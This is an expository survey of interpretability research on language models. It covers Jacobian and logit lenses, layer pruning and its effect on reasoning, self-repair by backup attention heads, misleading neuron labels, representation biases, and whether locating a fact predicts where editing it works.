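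The Jacobian lens's readings of Sonnet 4.5 fell into three bands of layers. Up to about layer 38, the readings were mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, they contained words related to the content of the text or the task, and these words often stayed near the top of the ranking from one token to the next. In the last few layers, the readings switched to the token the model was about to write.

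One prompt asked the model to count to five and introspect deeply, and the model answered with a plain count. The middle-layer readings, however, included "halfway" and "done", which tracked its progress, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In the last few layers, the next token replaced these words. Someone who read just the output and the final layers would have seen only the counting.

These readings show only that the words can be decoded. To test whether the model used such concepts, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one for another in the activations. The model answered 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but it answered 6 when they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant". Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the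 smaller Haiku 4.5.

The lens can also show the same concept in two tasks when the model uses it in only one. When the model was given a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the readings whether the task was to continue the passage or to name a famous author in its language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. As with probes, a concept that the lens can decode may have no causal role in the task, even though this lens is built from causal effects.

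### What the Jacobian lens misses

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts whose intermediate concepts they already knew. The Jacobian lens recovered the concepts best on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. On prompts that required multi-step reasoning, removing the direction that the Jacobian lens gave for the concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction given by either older lens. They still found the logit lens useful because it recovered much of the same content from roughly layer 62 upwards.

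Even the best of these tools, applied at every layer, leaves most of the network's activity unread. A few dozen Jacobian lens directions never reconstructed more than 10% of an activation's variation. The part they reconstruct seems to matter disproportionately for reasoning and for what the model can report, and less for the other things a model does.

In a line-wrapping example, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 text broken into lines of similar length, and the model continued it with breaks in about the right places, which requires tracking the length of each line. The lens readings contained no numbers, so someone relying on them would have concluded that the model was not counting. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the readings at twenty positions. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer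 to 65, but the same swap did not move the line breaks. The model evidently tracked length in a form that the lens could not show, and converted it into words only when the question required it.

The lens can also show only concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection", the practice of hiding instructions in text that a model will read, appears as two separate words that the investigator has to connect. The readings do not show how the model relates the concepts they list, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight". Some readings made no sense to the researchers, who could not tell whether they were noise or content they failed to recognise.

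They could not fully explain the noisy first third of the network either. The early layers may hold nothing that the model could put into words, or the averaged Jacobian may be too crude across so many layers. One experiment suggests that something real changes near layer 38. The researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the blend, but from around layer 38 it jumped to one country or the other. This measurement did not use the lens, so the boundary is probably not an artefact of it, though this does not show that the layers below are empty.

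Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, found a different kind of failure. They studied two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B, as the models reasoned through small mazes, choosing at each step to go up, down, left or right. At each token of the reasoning, the researchers measured how much probability the Jacobian lens gave to words about direction. They then trained probes to predict the move the model would make if they cut off its reasoning at that point.

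In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on randomly chosen tokens was right 75% of the time on the tokens where the lens showed the most direction-related probability, compared with 66% on random tokens. The lens was therefore good at finding where the information was, but its top-ranked direction was correct only 27% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. An investigator using the lens to find out which way the model was heading would have learned almost nothing, while a probe on the same layer would usually have given the right answer. Dimofte and colleagues did not test whether the model used what the probes found, so the result concerns only decodability.

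### Two attempts at replication

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* also reports tests of the Jacobian lens on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, with the lens fitted on 25 prompts. The results on multilingual prompts and misspelled words held up. The poetry and arithmetic results did not, which the reviewers attribute to possible errors in their replication or to a weaker model. On questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate, so those tests gave little support to the idea that the lens had found a separate step. The reviewers accept Anthropic's main claims but expect the lens to miss important content and produce many false positives. They recommend using it to suggest hypotheses and checking those by other means.

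The new Jacobian lens did much worse in an independent test on GPT-2. The test used 60 prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the model's final next-token prediction at each layer. On GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. On GPT-2 medium, it did better at only one of 23 layers, where the median ranks were 220 and 221. In the early layers of the small model, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the predicted token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it in the top 43 throughout.

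This result does not contradict the main finding of Gurnee and colleagues, because the test did not look for known intermediate concepts. Its headline comparison measured how well each lens matches the model's next token, which the Jacobian lens does badly by design. Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that it was the worst of the three lenses at this. They considered that an advantage, because a lens that anticipates the output tends to hide the steps before it.

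A second comparison is harder to dismiss because it tests something the Jacobian lens is supposed to do, which is pick up words the model may write later. The lens also did worse at predicting each of the next five tokens, and on GPT-2 medium the gap was larger for tokens further ahead. Even so, the words a model is disposed to say on average across contexts may not be the ones that come next in a particular text.

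The GPT-2 models in this test were also tiny, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves little room for a correction to improve on it. The test fitted the Jacobian lens on only 30 sequences, and 150 in a repeat, but this is a less convincing explanation for the poor result, because ten prompts were enough on Sonnet 4.5 for the Jacobian lens to beat both alternatives at finding intermediate concepts. The GPT-2 results do suggest that the benefit may not extend to small models, a question that Gurnee and colleagues had left open.

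In the same test, the Jacobian lens began winning at 7 of the 11 layers after the test's author set all but the largest 1% of the entries in the Jacobian to zero. But across all 60 prompts it had only nine different top readings, all filler such as commas and spaces. Filler is so common that a lens can score well, ranking the right token fairly high on average, while extracting nothing from the activation.

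### Does the logit lens err on the safe side?

The plain logit lens is still widely used despite its successors, including in tests of whether a model has really lost knowledge that someone tried to erase. It therefore matters whether the lens's errors are biased in a known direction.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the logit lens to estimate when models that write out their reasoning commit to an answer. At the end of each written step, the researchers read off the probability that the lens gave to the correct answer, and counted the model as committed if it exceeded 0.3. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, commitment by this measure matched the appearance of the answer in the text on only 61.9% of steps. Often the model counted as committed while the text still appeared to be working towards the answer.

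To check the logit lens, Li and colleagues compared it with Patchscopes, a method that copies an activation into a separate prompt and has the model put it into words. At middle depth, the two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps. In the other 24.4%, Patchscopes found a commitment and the lens did not. Li and colleagues conclude that the lens is "conservative", meaning that it may miss a commitment but rarely reports one that isn't there.

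The figures support this less firmly than they seem to. A lens that never found any commitment at middle depth would also have no findings of its own there, and Li and colleagues report that the answer's probability often rises sharply only near the last layers. At the final layer, where the lens has more to find, the share of steps where it alone found a commitment rose to 1.5%, which is still low. Patchscopes is not a reliable standard either, since a model asked to describe an activation may produce something that the activation does not contain. The 24.4% is therefore a rate of disagreement, not a measured rate of misses. The tuned lens agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of the steps compared, but it ends in the same output step and could miss the same things.

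The model's written reasoning reveals at least one miss by the lens. Qwen2.5-14B was asked for the minimum of an expression and wrote out the inequality showing that it could not be less than 16. The lens gave the answer a probability of zero at that step and 1 at the next, where the model wrote that the minimum was 16. The lens detected the answer when the model was ready to write it, one step after the model had derived it.

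The lens can also produce false positives that Patchscopes might not expose. On a multiple-choice physics question, it gave the correct option, B, a probability of at least 0.89 through all 15 steps, while the written calculation arrived at a different value. Li and colleagues describe the model as knowing the answer, but an early leaning towards the letter B that happened to be right would have produced the same reading.

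A lens whose only errors are missed commitments is reliable enough for some purposes but not others. It can support the claim that models often decide before their text shows it, because misses only make the estimate too low. Misses can exaggerate the problem as well as hide it in the 61.9% figure, because a step counts as a mismatch when the text has already stated the answer but the lens overlooks the commitment. For an auditor trying to establish that a model has not settled on a harmful course of action, a missed commitment is the dangerous error.

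### A layer pattern that did not transfer

Lens readings have also led people to general beliefs about which layers do what. One is that factual knowledge enters the prediction gradually, in the later layers. A method called DoLa turns this into a way of making models more truthful. It compares the logit lens reading at an earlier layer with the final output and scores each plausible token x by

score(x) = log(final probability of x / earlier probability of x).

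The method chooses the token whose probability has grown the most. If the later layers add factual information, this should favour true answers over merely likely ones.

The paper that introduced DoLa tested it on the first generation of Meta's Llama models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ten models from seven families, searching for the best settings for each. On a test of common misconceptions, DoLa raised the accuracy of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama from 26% to 32%, and that of Pythia 6.9B from 23% to 26%. Accuracy did not change for five other models, including Llama 3 in two sizes. It fell for the remaining three, including Qwen 2 72B, which dropped from 44% to 39%.

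Da Silva and colleagues plotted the readings layer by layer and found little sign of the gradual build-up. The probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low, then began to rise sharply at the same layer. Before that layer the two were indistinguishable, so subtracting an early reading could hardly favour the correct answer. DoLa did not improve Llama 2 7B on this test, although it had worked on that model's direct predecessor. Anyone who relies on a layer pattern therefore needs to confirm it in the model under inspection, even if it was first found in a model from the same developer.

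## Deep layers that seemed removable until the model had to reason

In early logit lens readings of GPT-2, the prediction was often close to final well before the last layer, which suggests that the remaining layers do little. Layer pruning tests this directly. Researchers delete whole layers from a trained model and feed the output of the layer before the gap into the layer after it. If the shallower model still works, it also saves compute.

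Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted from each of seven open models the run of consecutive layers that changed the residual stream least, then trained the model a little more to repair the damage. They tested the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and problem solving. Scores stayed roughly flat until 45–55% of the layers were gone in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B and 20% in the Qwen models. Past those points, scores dropped abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers concluded that either training makes poor use of the deeper layers or the shallow layers store most of the knowledge.

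The researchers treated the residual stream as a running total to which each layer adds. If a layer adds very little, the next layer receives almost the same input with or without it. Most deep layers added very little, but the last layer usually added more, and the researchers advised against removing it.

They also looked for tests on which pruning did harm, and found some. Errors in predicting ordinary text grew steadily with each layer removed. Llama 2 70B got worse on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, as soon as any layers were removed. The paper already suggested that deep layers matter for reasoning. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the simpler message, that pruning does almost no harm, still spread widely.

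### A small change that decides the answer

Researchers usually measure how much a layer changes the stream by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors:

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖).

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A layer's importance is then 1 minus the cosine similarity between the states before and after it, averaged over many tokens. (Gromov and colleagues used the angle between the two states, which measures much the same thing.)

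A layer can score near zero on this measure and still change the model's answer. Suppose the state before a layer is (10, 0) and the layer adds (0, 1), giving (10, 1). The cosine similarity is 100 / (10 × √101), or about 0.995, so the layer's importance is only 0.005. Suppose the model then chooses between tokens A and B by taking the dot product of the state and (−0.2, 4), and picks A if the result is positive. Without the layer, the result is −0.2 × 10 + 4 × 0 = −2, so the model picks B. With the layer, the result is −0.2 × 10 + 4 × 1 = +2, so it picks A. The probability of A rises from 12% to 88%.

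He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, give a useful approximation for small updates:

importance ≈ ‖u‖² / (2‖h‖²),

where h is the state before the layer and u is the part of the update at right angles to it. Because of the squares, an update a tenth as long as the state has an importance of 0.005, and one a hundredth as long has an importance of 0.00005. Nothing in the formula depends on which directions the later layers and the output step respond to.

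Later layers can also magnify a faint signal. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that a model can answer every question in a dataset correctly, yet get them all wrong without its lowest-scoring layer, even if that layer's importance score is arbitrarily close to zero. In their construction, one layer adds a large number to a coordinate that the output step ignores. The next layer writes a weak signal for the right answer, and a third amplifies the signal and removes the large number. The second layer looks unimportant only because its signal is so small compared with the large number.

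That model is a worst case built by hand, but trained models show milder versions of the problem. Layer 16 of the open model OLMo has low importance by cosine similarity, yet removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. Hinostroza and colleagues compared each layer's cosine score with the damage from removing it, over the middle 28 layers of OLMo, Mistral and Pythia. The strength of the correlation ranged from 0.15 in OLMo to 0.46 in Pythia, where 1 would be perfect. The cosine ranking put a layer in exactly the right place 6.2% of the time, compared with about 3.6% for a random ordering. Many of the misses were small, but 53.6% of all placements were substantially wrong.

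### Likelihood and generation scoring

The other evidence for pruning was the MMLU score, which depends on how the tester collects the answers. In likelihood scoring, the tester compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and counts the most probable one as its answer, even if the model would have written something else. In generation scoring, the model has to write the answer itself, so each token must be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary.

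Suppose an intact model gives the correct option C a score of 6, an irrelevant word 5 and the other options no more than 3. If pruning lowers C's score to 4 and doesn't change the others, likelihood scoring still counts the answer as correct because it compares only the options, but the model would now write the irrelevant word.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and scored the models on MMLU in three ways. Two methods used likelihoods, one of the answer options and the other of a continuation of the text, and under both, scores fell mainly when the earliest layers were removed. In the third, the models generated their answers, and removing middle and deep layers also lowered scores substantially. The models and benchmark were the same, so the apparent importance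 of the deeper layers depended on the scoring method, and someone who used only likelihoods would have concluded that most of the network was dispensable.

The gap was also wide in mathematics. On MathQA, a multiple-choice test scored by likelihood, Llama 3.1 8B lost at most about 8 percentage points. On GSM8K, where it had to write out a solution, the worst losses were around 60 points, mainly from removing early and middle layers. In Qwen3 8B, GSM8K accuracy fell sharply without layers such as 6, 23 or 35, and the largest drops exceeded 50 points. Of these three, layer 23 is the strongest evidence against the original verdict, because layer 6 is fairly early and layer 35 is the model's last, which Gromov and colleagues had already said to keep.

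He and colleagues found an even starker contrast after removing the MLP blocks from eight layers of Mistral 7B Instruct. Its MMLU score fell from 62.1% to 59.1%, while its GSM8K score fell from 48.4% to zero. They argue that pruning changes the activations and token scores only slightly, but the softmax can turn these slight changes into large differences in probability. When the model generates text, a wrong token enters the context and makes further errors more likely. Multiple-choice scoring involves a single comparison of a handful of tokens, so errors can't build up.

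A model that fails to write the right answer may still be close to producing it. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Benchmark Illusion* by removing half of the individual weights in Qwen3 8B, rather than whole layers. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model wrote "Around 1427". The pruned model wrote "the 15th century", which the test marked wrong, but it still picked the right date from a list. The first token of the correct answer had slipped to third place in the pruned model's ranking of possible next tokens, which was typical of such cases.

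Across nine languages, accuracy on written answers fell from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the chance that at least one of ten sampled answers was right fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. In smaller Qwen models, however, pruning damaged multiple-choice answers at least as much as written ones, so the knowledge itself was probably lost.

When Gromov and colleagues had Llama 2 70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, its score still stayed fairly flat under pruning. The intact model scored only about 43% in this format, compared with 69% normally, so its score had less room to fall. But the result suggests that the effect of pruning depends on the content of a task as well as the length of the answer.

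### What retraining repairs

Gromov and colleagues briefly retrained their pruned models. Wang and colleagues tested whether retraining can also restore reasoning, using the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, whose problems can take a model thousands of tokens to solve. Qwen3 8B scored close to zero after 10% of its layers were removed. Models like this normally do better when allowed to reason for longer, but with two or three layers missing, the extra reasoning barely helped.

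Many of the pruned models got stuck in loops. With a single layer removed, the 7-billion-parameter model s1.1 correctly worked out that a problem depended on the prime number 17, then kept repeating the same statement about 17. Retraining on worked solutions almost eliminated such verbatim repetition, so an investigator who checked only for looping text would have judged the model repaired. But on the same problem, the retrained model wrote a tidy solution based on the wrong prime, 11, and answered 5 instead of 110.

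In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which lost skills caused these failures. They removed about a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained each one on answers its intact version had written. In their best result on written tasks, a Llama 3.1 8B model regained about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on written tests of mathematics, coding and summarising.

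| Test | Model | Intact | Pruned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| GSM8K | Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| One-digit arithmetic | Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 37% | 74% |
| Supplying a missing bracket | Qwen 2.5 7B | 85% | 40% | 49.5% |

For the GSM8K rows, the researchers retrained all the weights on GSM8K's own training problems, so the conditions were favourable. For the other two rows, they used general instructions. The arithmetic test asks for a single digit in answer to questions such as "(7 + 5) − 6", so errors can't accumulate. Qwen still lost 59 points on it after pruning, so it had lost some of its ability to calculate as well as to write a long solution. Recovery was even smaller on the bracket test, which asks for the one missing symbol in a line of code.

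Shrestha and colleagues also had another model classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the intact Qwen and 100 from a pruned version retrained on general instructions. Pure calculation errors rose from 14 to 23, while logic errors were nearly unchanged at 67 and 66. The pruned version gave nearly seven times as many wrong answers in total, so the similar counts don't show that pruning spared the model's logic. If the samples are representative, logic errors rose from about 7 in every 100 questions to about 47 and account for most of the new failures.

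Retraining on ten times as much data improved Qwen's GSM8K score, but the model's average over the written tests hardly changed because other scores fell. Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that recovery is impossible, and developers with far more data and computing power might manage it.

When Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of a model's layers and retrained it, removing layers at random worked nearly as well as choosing them carefully. Good performance after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the removed layers did little. This caveat applies less to the original MMLU result, because retraining improved those scores only modestly.

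### Is every layer essential?

Wang and colleagues also removed single layers in turn and concluded that almost all of them matter for long reasoning. Hinostroza and colleagues argue that such conclusions can go too far, and that part of the damage in pruning experiments comes from using cosine similarity to choose the layers. They rank layers by the accuracy that the model loses without them:

importance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (accuracy with it − chance).

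A score of 0 means that removing the layer doesn't change accuracy, 1 means that accuracy falls to chance, and a negative score means that accuracy improves. They remove the layer with the lowest score, measure the rest again, and repeat.

With this method, Llama 3 8B lost 22% of its layers and still scored over 75% on HellaSwag, compared with about 79% when intact. This is good evidence that HellaSwag, which Gromov and colleagues had treated as a reasoning test, doesn't require every layer. But HellaSwag is multiple choice, and Song and colleagues had also found that removing a middle or late layer from a similar Llama model hardly affected its HellaSwag score. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out its reasoning, Hinostroza and colleagues report minimal loss only when no more than two layers are removed.

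Shrestha and colleagues found a similar pattern when they chose which layers to remove by measured loss and then retrained Qwen 2.5 7B. The model kept 94% of its original GSM8K score with two layers missing, 82% with five and 59% with seven. A few layers seem expendable for this kind of reasoning, but far fewer than the half that the Llama 2 models could lose on MMLU. In the GSM8K experiment in the table, the researchers had already chosen Qwen's layers by their measured effect on GSM8K, so better selection did not close the gap there either.

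Measured accuracy is also an imperfect guide to a layer's importance. A layer's score can change once other layers are removed, partly because the remaining components can compensate for a missing one. On a set of maths problems, Mistral 7B scored 22% when Hinostroza and colleagues removed the eight layers that had looked least important at the start, but 44% when they measured the layers again after each removal.

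The scores also depend on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo cut accuracy by about 41% on the maths problems but only about 1% on a set of coding instructions. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama 3 8B, using different text to choose which quarter. The model scored 63% on the MMLU test when they used MMLU's training questions, close to its original 65%, but 28.5% when they used ordinary web text, which is barely better than guessing.

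## Attention heads, neurons and stored facts judged one at a time

Removing a whole layer can damage several mechanisms at once, so researchers studying how a model produces one particular kind of answer usually test smaller parts, such as single attention heads, neurons or directions. These tests are more precise, but the rest of the network can hide what a component does, and a component that seems easy to interpret may do something else on other inputs.

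### The name movers and their backups

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences about one person giving something to another. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The right name scored 3.56 points higher than the other on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

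The researchers worked backwards from the output, using a form of activation patching that changes only what one head passes to a chosen part of the model. They found a circuit of 26 heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" has already appeared and pass on its position. Others use that position to steer attention away from "John". Three name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the end of the sentence. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

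They then ablated all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences that contained three unrelated names. The right name's lead fell by only 5%. Someone who had run only this test would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. But when the researchers repeated their patching on the damaged model, they found that other heads were now writing the name. They called the eight most influential of these backup name mover heads. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, while the others did different things, such as copying both names equally.

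The backups are also hard to find by ablating one head at a time, because removing a backup does little while the name movers are working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, which separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUC of only 0.60. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed raised the AUC to 0.94.

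Even the 26-head circuit was incomplete. With every other head ablated, it kept 87% of the right name's lead. Wang and colleagues then ran a stricter test, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and comparing how the two performed. They performed alike when the researchers removed heads at random or a whole class, such as the name movers. But a search for the worst combinations found some that left the circuit and the model 3.09 points apart, so the model had ways of finding the name that the circuit did not include.

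The circuit did lead to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should cause errors. With that sentence added, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect.

### How much of the loss the model makes up

A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the right answer's score, ignoring anything that later parts of the model do with that output. Researchers compare it with the drop they see when they ablate the head:

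self-repair = direct effect − drop in the score after ablation.

If a head adds 3 points to the right answer's score but removing it lowers the score by only 1, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 2.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how much the later parts of a model compensate when one layer is disrupted. They used a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, and gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport a player plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later parts of the model restored about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, disrupting a layer with a direct effect of 3 on the score would lower the score by only about 0.9.

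Later layers also compensated more when the ablated layer had a larger direct effect. At layer 23 of 32, the size of that effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation. A ranking based on ablation can therefore understate the importance of the parts that contribute most.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead of whole attention layers, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in the later layers of models from several families, but it was partial on average and varied erratically between tokens. For the same head, later components sometimes compensated for almost none of the loss and sometimes for more than all of it, so that the model did better without the head. An investigator therefore can't recover a head's direct effect by applying a standard correction to the ablation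 result.

### Backup, opposition and rescaling

In the example, the missing 2 points might come from a backup head that starts adding 2 after the ablation. They might also come from a part that stops subtracting. Suppose that in the intact model, a later neuron subtracts 2 whenever the head adds 3. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 1 and the formula again gives a self-repair of 2. But in this case the ablation was not misleading, because the head and the neuron it triggers added only 1 point together.

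When an attention layer in Chinchilla was ablated, a later one often took over, but at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLP blocks that normally push the top answer's score down. Rushing and Nanda traced some of this opposition to a few neurons at a time. In Llama 7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP block, a single neuron often compensated for a tenth of an ablated head's direct effect, and the neurons that did this differed between prompts.

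The final normalisation step also contributes to self-repair, though it doesn't respond specifically to the damage. It divides the final vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so this division scales up everything that remains. Suppose the right answer's score is 12, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The new score is 1.02 × 11.5 = 11.73, so the drop is 0.27 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

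Researchers still don't know why models have backups. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But DeepMind trained its Chinchilla model without dropout, and the model still compensated when parts of it were disabled.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that the backup heads may not be spares, because on general text they sometimes move names even when the name movers are intact. Perhaps several heads can do the same job, and the earliest one to detect that it needs doing also signals when it is done. If that head is missing, the signal is too, so a later head does the job. In support of this, the backup heads began moving names when the researchers gave them the input that the name movers normally receive. However, some basic kinds of head, such as those that look up the previous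 token, don't seem to have replacements, so this explanation covers only part of what models do.

More recent work also disagrees about how much of self-repair is a response to damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposing parts are already at work in the intact model, and that ablation only removes what they were opposing. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) finds a large role for backups in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). When researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt, the model recovered 0.97 points, 0.51 of them through parts other than the known opposing heads. The model also compensated when they stored the heads' weights less precisely instead of removing the heads, so self-repair isn't just an artefact of deletion.

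Opposition between components also seems to be more widespread in newer models than in GPT-2. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream when nothing is ablated. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, which means that the second cancels a fifth of the first if the two are equally long.

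The reversal was uneven, with some directions cancelled almost completely and others reinforced. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. A concept that someone finds in one layer's output may therefore be gone a layer later. Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2, the model used in much of the early work on circuits, or in Microsoft's Phi models.

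Rushing and Nanda think self-repair does limited harm to circuit mapping. Heads differ so much in importance that even greatly underestimating one rarely changes which heads researchers include in the circuit. Self-repair matters more to someone who disables a few heads to stop an unwanted behaviour, because the behaviour may continue almost unchanged, as it did when the name movers were disabled.

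### A neuron that seemed to stand for song titles

Ablation can make an important component appear to do nothing. Studying what activates a component can instead lead an investigator to give it a meaning it doesn't have.

The usual way to interpret a neuron is to find the texts that activate it most and look for what they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for neurons in BERT's final layer in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, and found that neuron 221 seemed to respond to something different in each dataset. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, those that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel", which suggested a neuron for song titles. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber. In a collection of novels, they described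 people taking things out of briefcases and coats.

To check whether neuron 221 was unusual, the researchers had two annotators look at lists of ten sentences without knowing whether each list held a neuron's top sentences or a random selection. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the neurons' lists, but in only 14% of the random ones. The patterns were therefore mostly real, but they changed with the source of the text. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four text collections. Randomly chosen directions showed patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82% of their lists.

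The main cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the activation space. Sorting a collection by one neuron's activation picks out the sentences at one edge of its region, which tend to be neighbours and so resemble each other in many ways. Sorting towns by latitude has a similar effect. Norway's northernmost towns are fishing ports and Italy's are Alpine villages, but latitude measures neither fishing nor mountains. The annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, with one reporting nearly three times as many per list as another.

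BERT has some directions with a more stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection of text, this was true of 23–30% of neuron–word pairs, but only 1.9% of pairs passed in all four collections. Anyone who names a neuron after looking at one kind of text is therefore likely to be describing the text as much as the neuron. Testing the name on other kinds of text would reveal most of these errors.

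### Simple features crowd out complex ones

More varied text doesn't help with another bias, in which some features take up far more of a network's activity than others. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to compute two independent properties of its input, one easy (linear) and one hard (highly nonlinear). The network computed both perfectly on new inputs. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations, and the hard one for only about 5%.

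Many methods use variance as a sign of importance. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions along which activations vary most. Here the top directions separated the inputs neatly by the easy property and showed no clear trace of the hard one. Even the single neurons that carried information about the hard property usually varied more with the easy one. When the researchers compared whole networks, the network that computed both properties looked very similar to those that computed only the easy one and very different from those that computed only the hard one. An investigator who relied on any of these methods could easily conclude that the network had never learned the hard property.

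A linear probe trained on the hard property would have detected it, because the network's last step is a linear classifier that computes both properties from this layer. But the investigator would have to suspect that the property was there before training a probe for it.

Part of the bias arises because networks usually learn simple features first, and features learned first take up more of the activity. Training the network on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A network can also compute a nonlinear property in several ways, which spreads the property's signal across more directions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which first reported these experiments, found that a feature's frequency in the training data matters too.

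The networks in these experiments were small and their data artificial, so the ratio of 50 to 5 may not carry over to a large language model. But Lampinen and colleagues point to similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data. Such a bias would hide a dangerous skill that is complicated and rare in the training data.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Researchers also try to find where a model stores a fact, partly because this should show where to change it. One method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. The researcher adds random noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" fell from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at a few layers and measures how much of the lost probability comes back:

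tracing effect = (restored probability − noised probability) / (original probability − noised probability).

In causal tracing, a strong effect at particular layers suggests that those layers carry the fact. The researchers who invented the technique used it to choose which layers to edit with ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP block. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, they chose layer 6. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found the right layer.

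Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and used ROME at various layers to replace it with a falsehood, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

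The strength of the tracing effect at a layer was a poor guide to how well editing that layer would work. At layer 6 the correlation between the two was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across layers, the choice of edit layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the edits' success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. For many facts, the tracing effect was strongest at layers well away from those that the standard methods edit, and the edits still worked.

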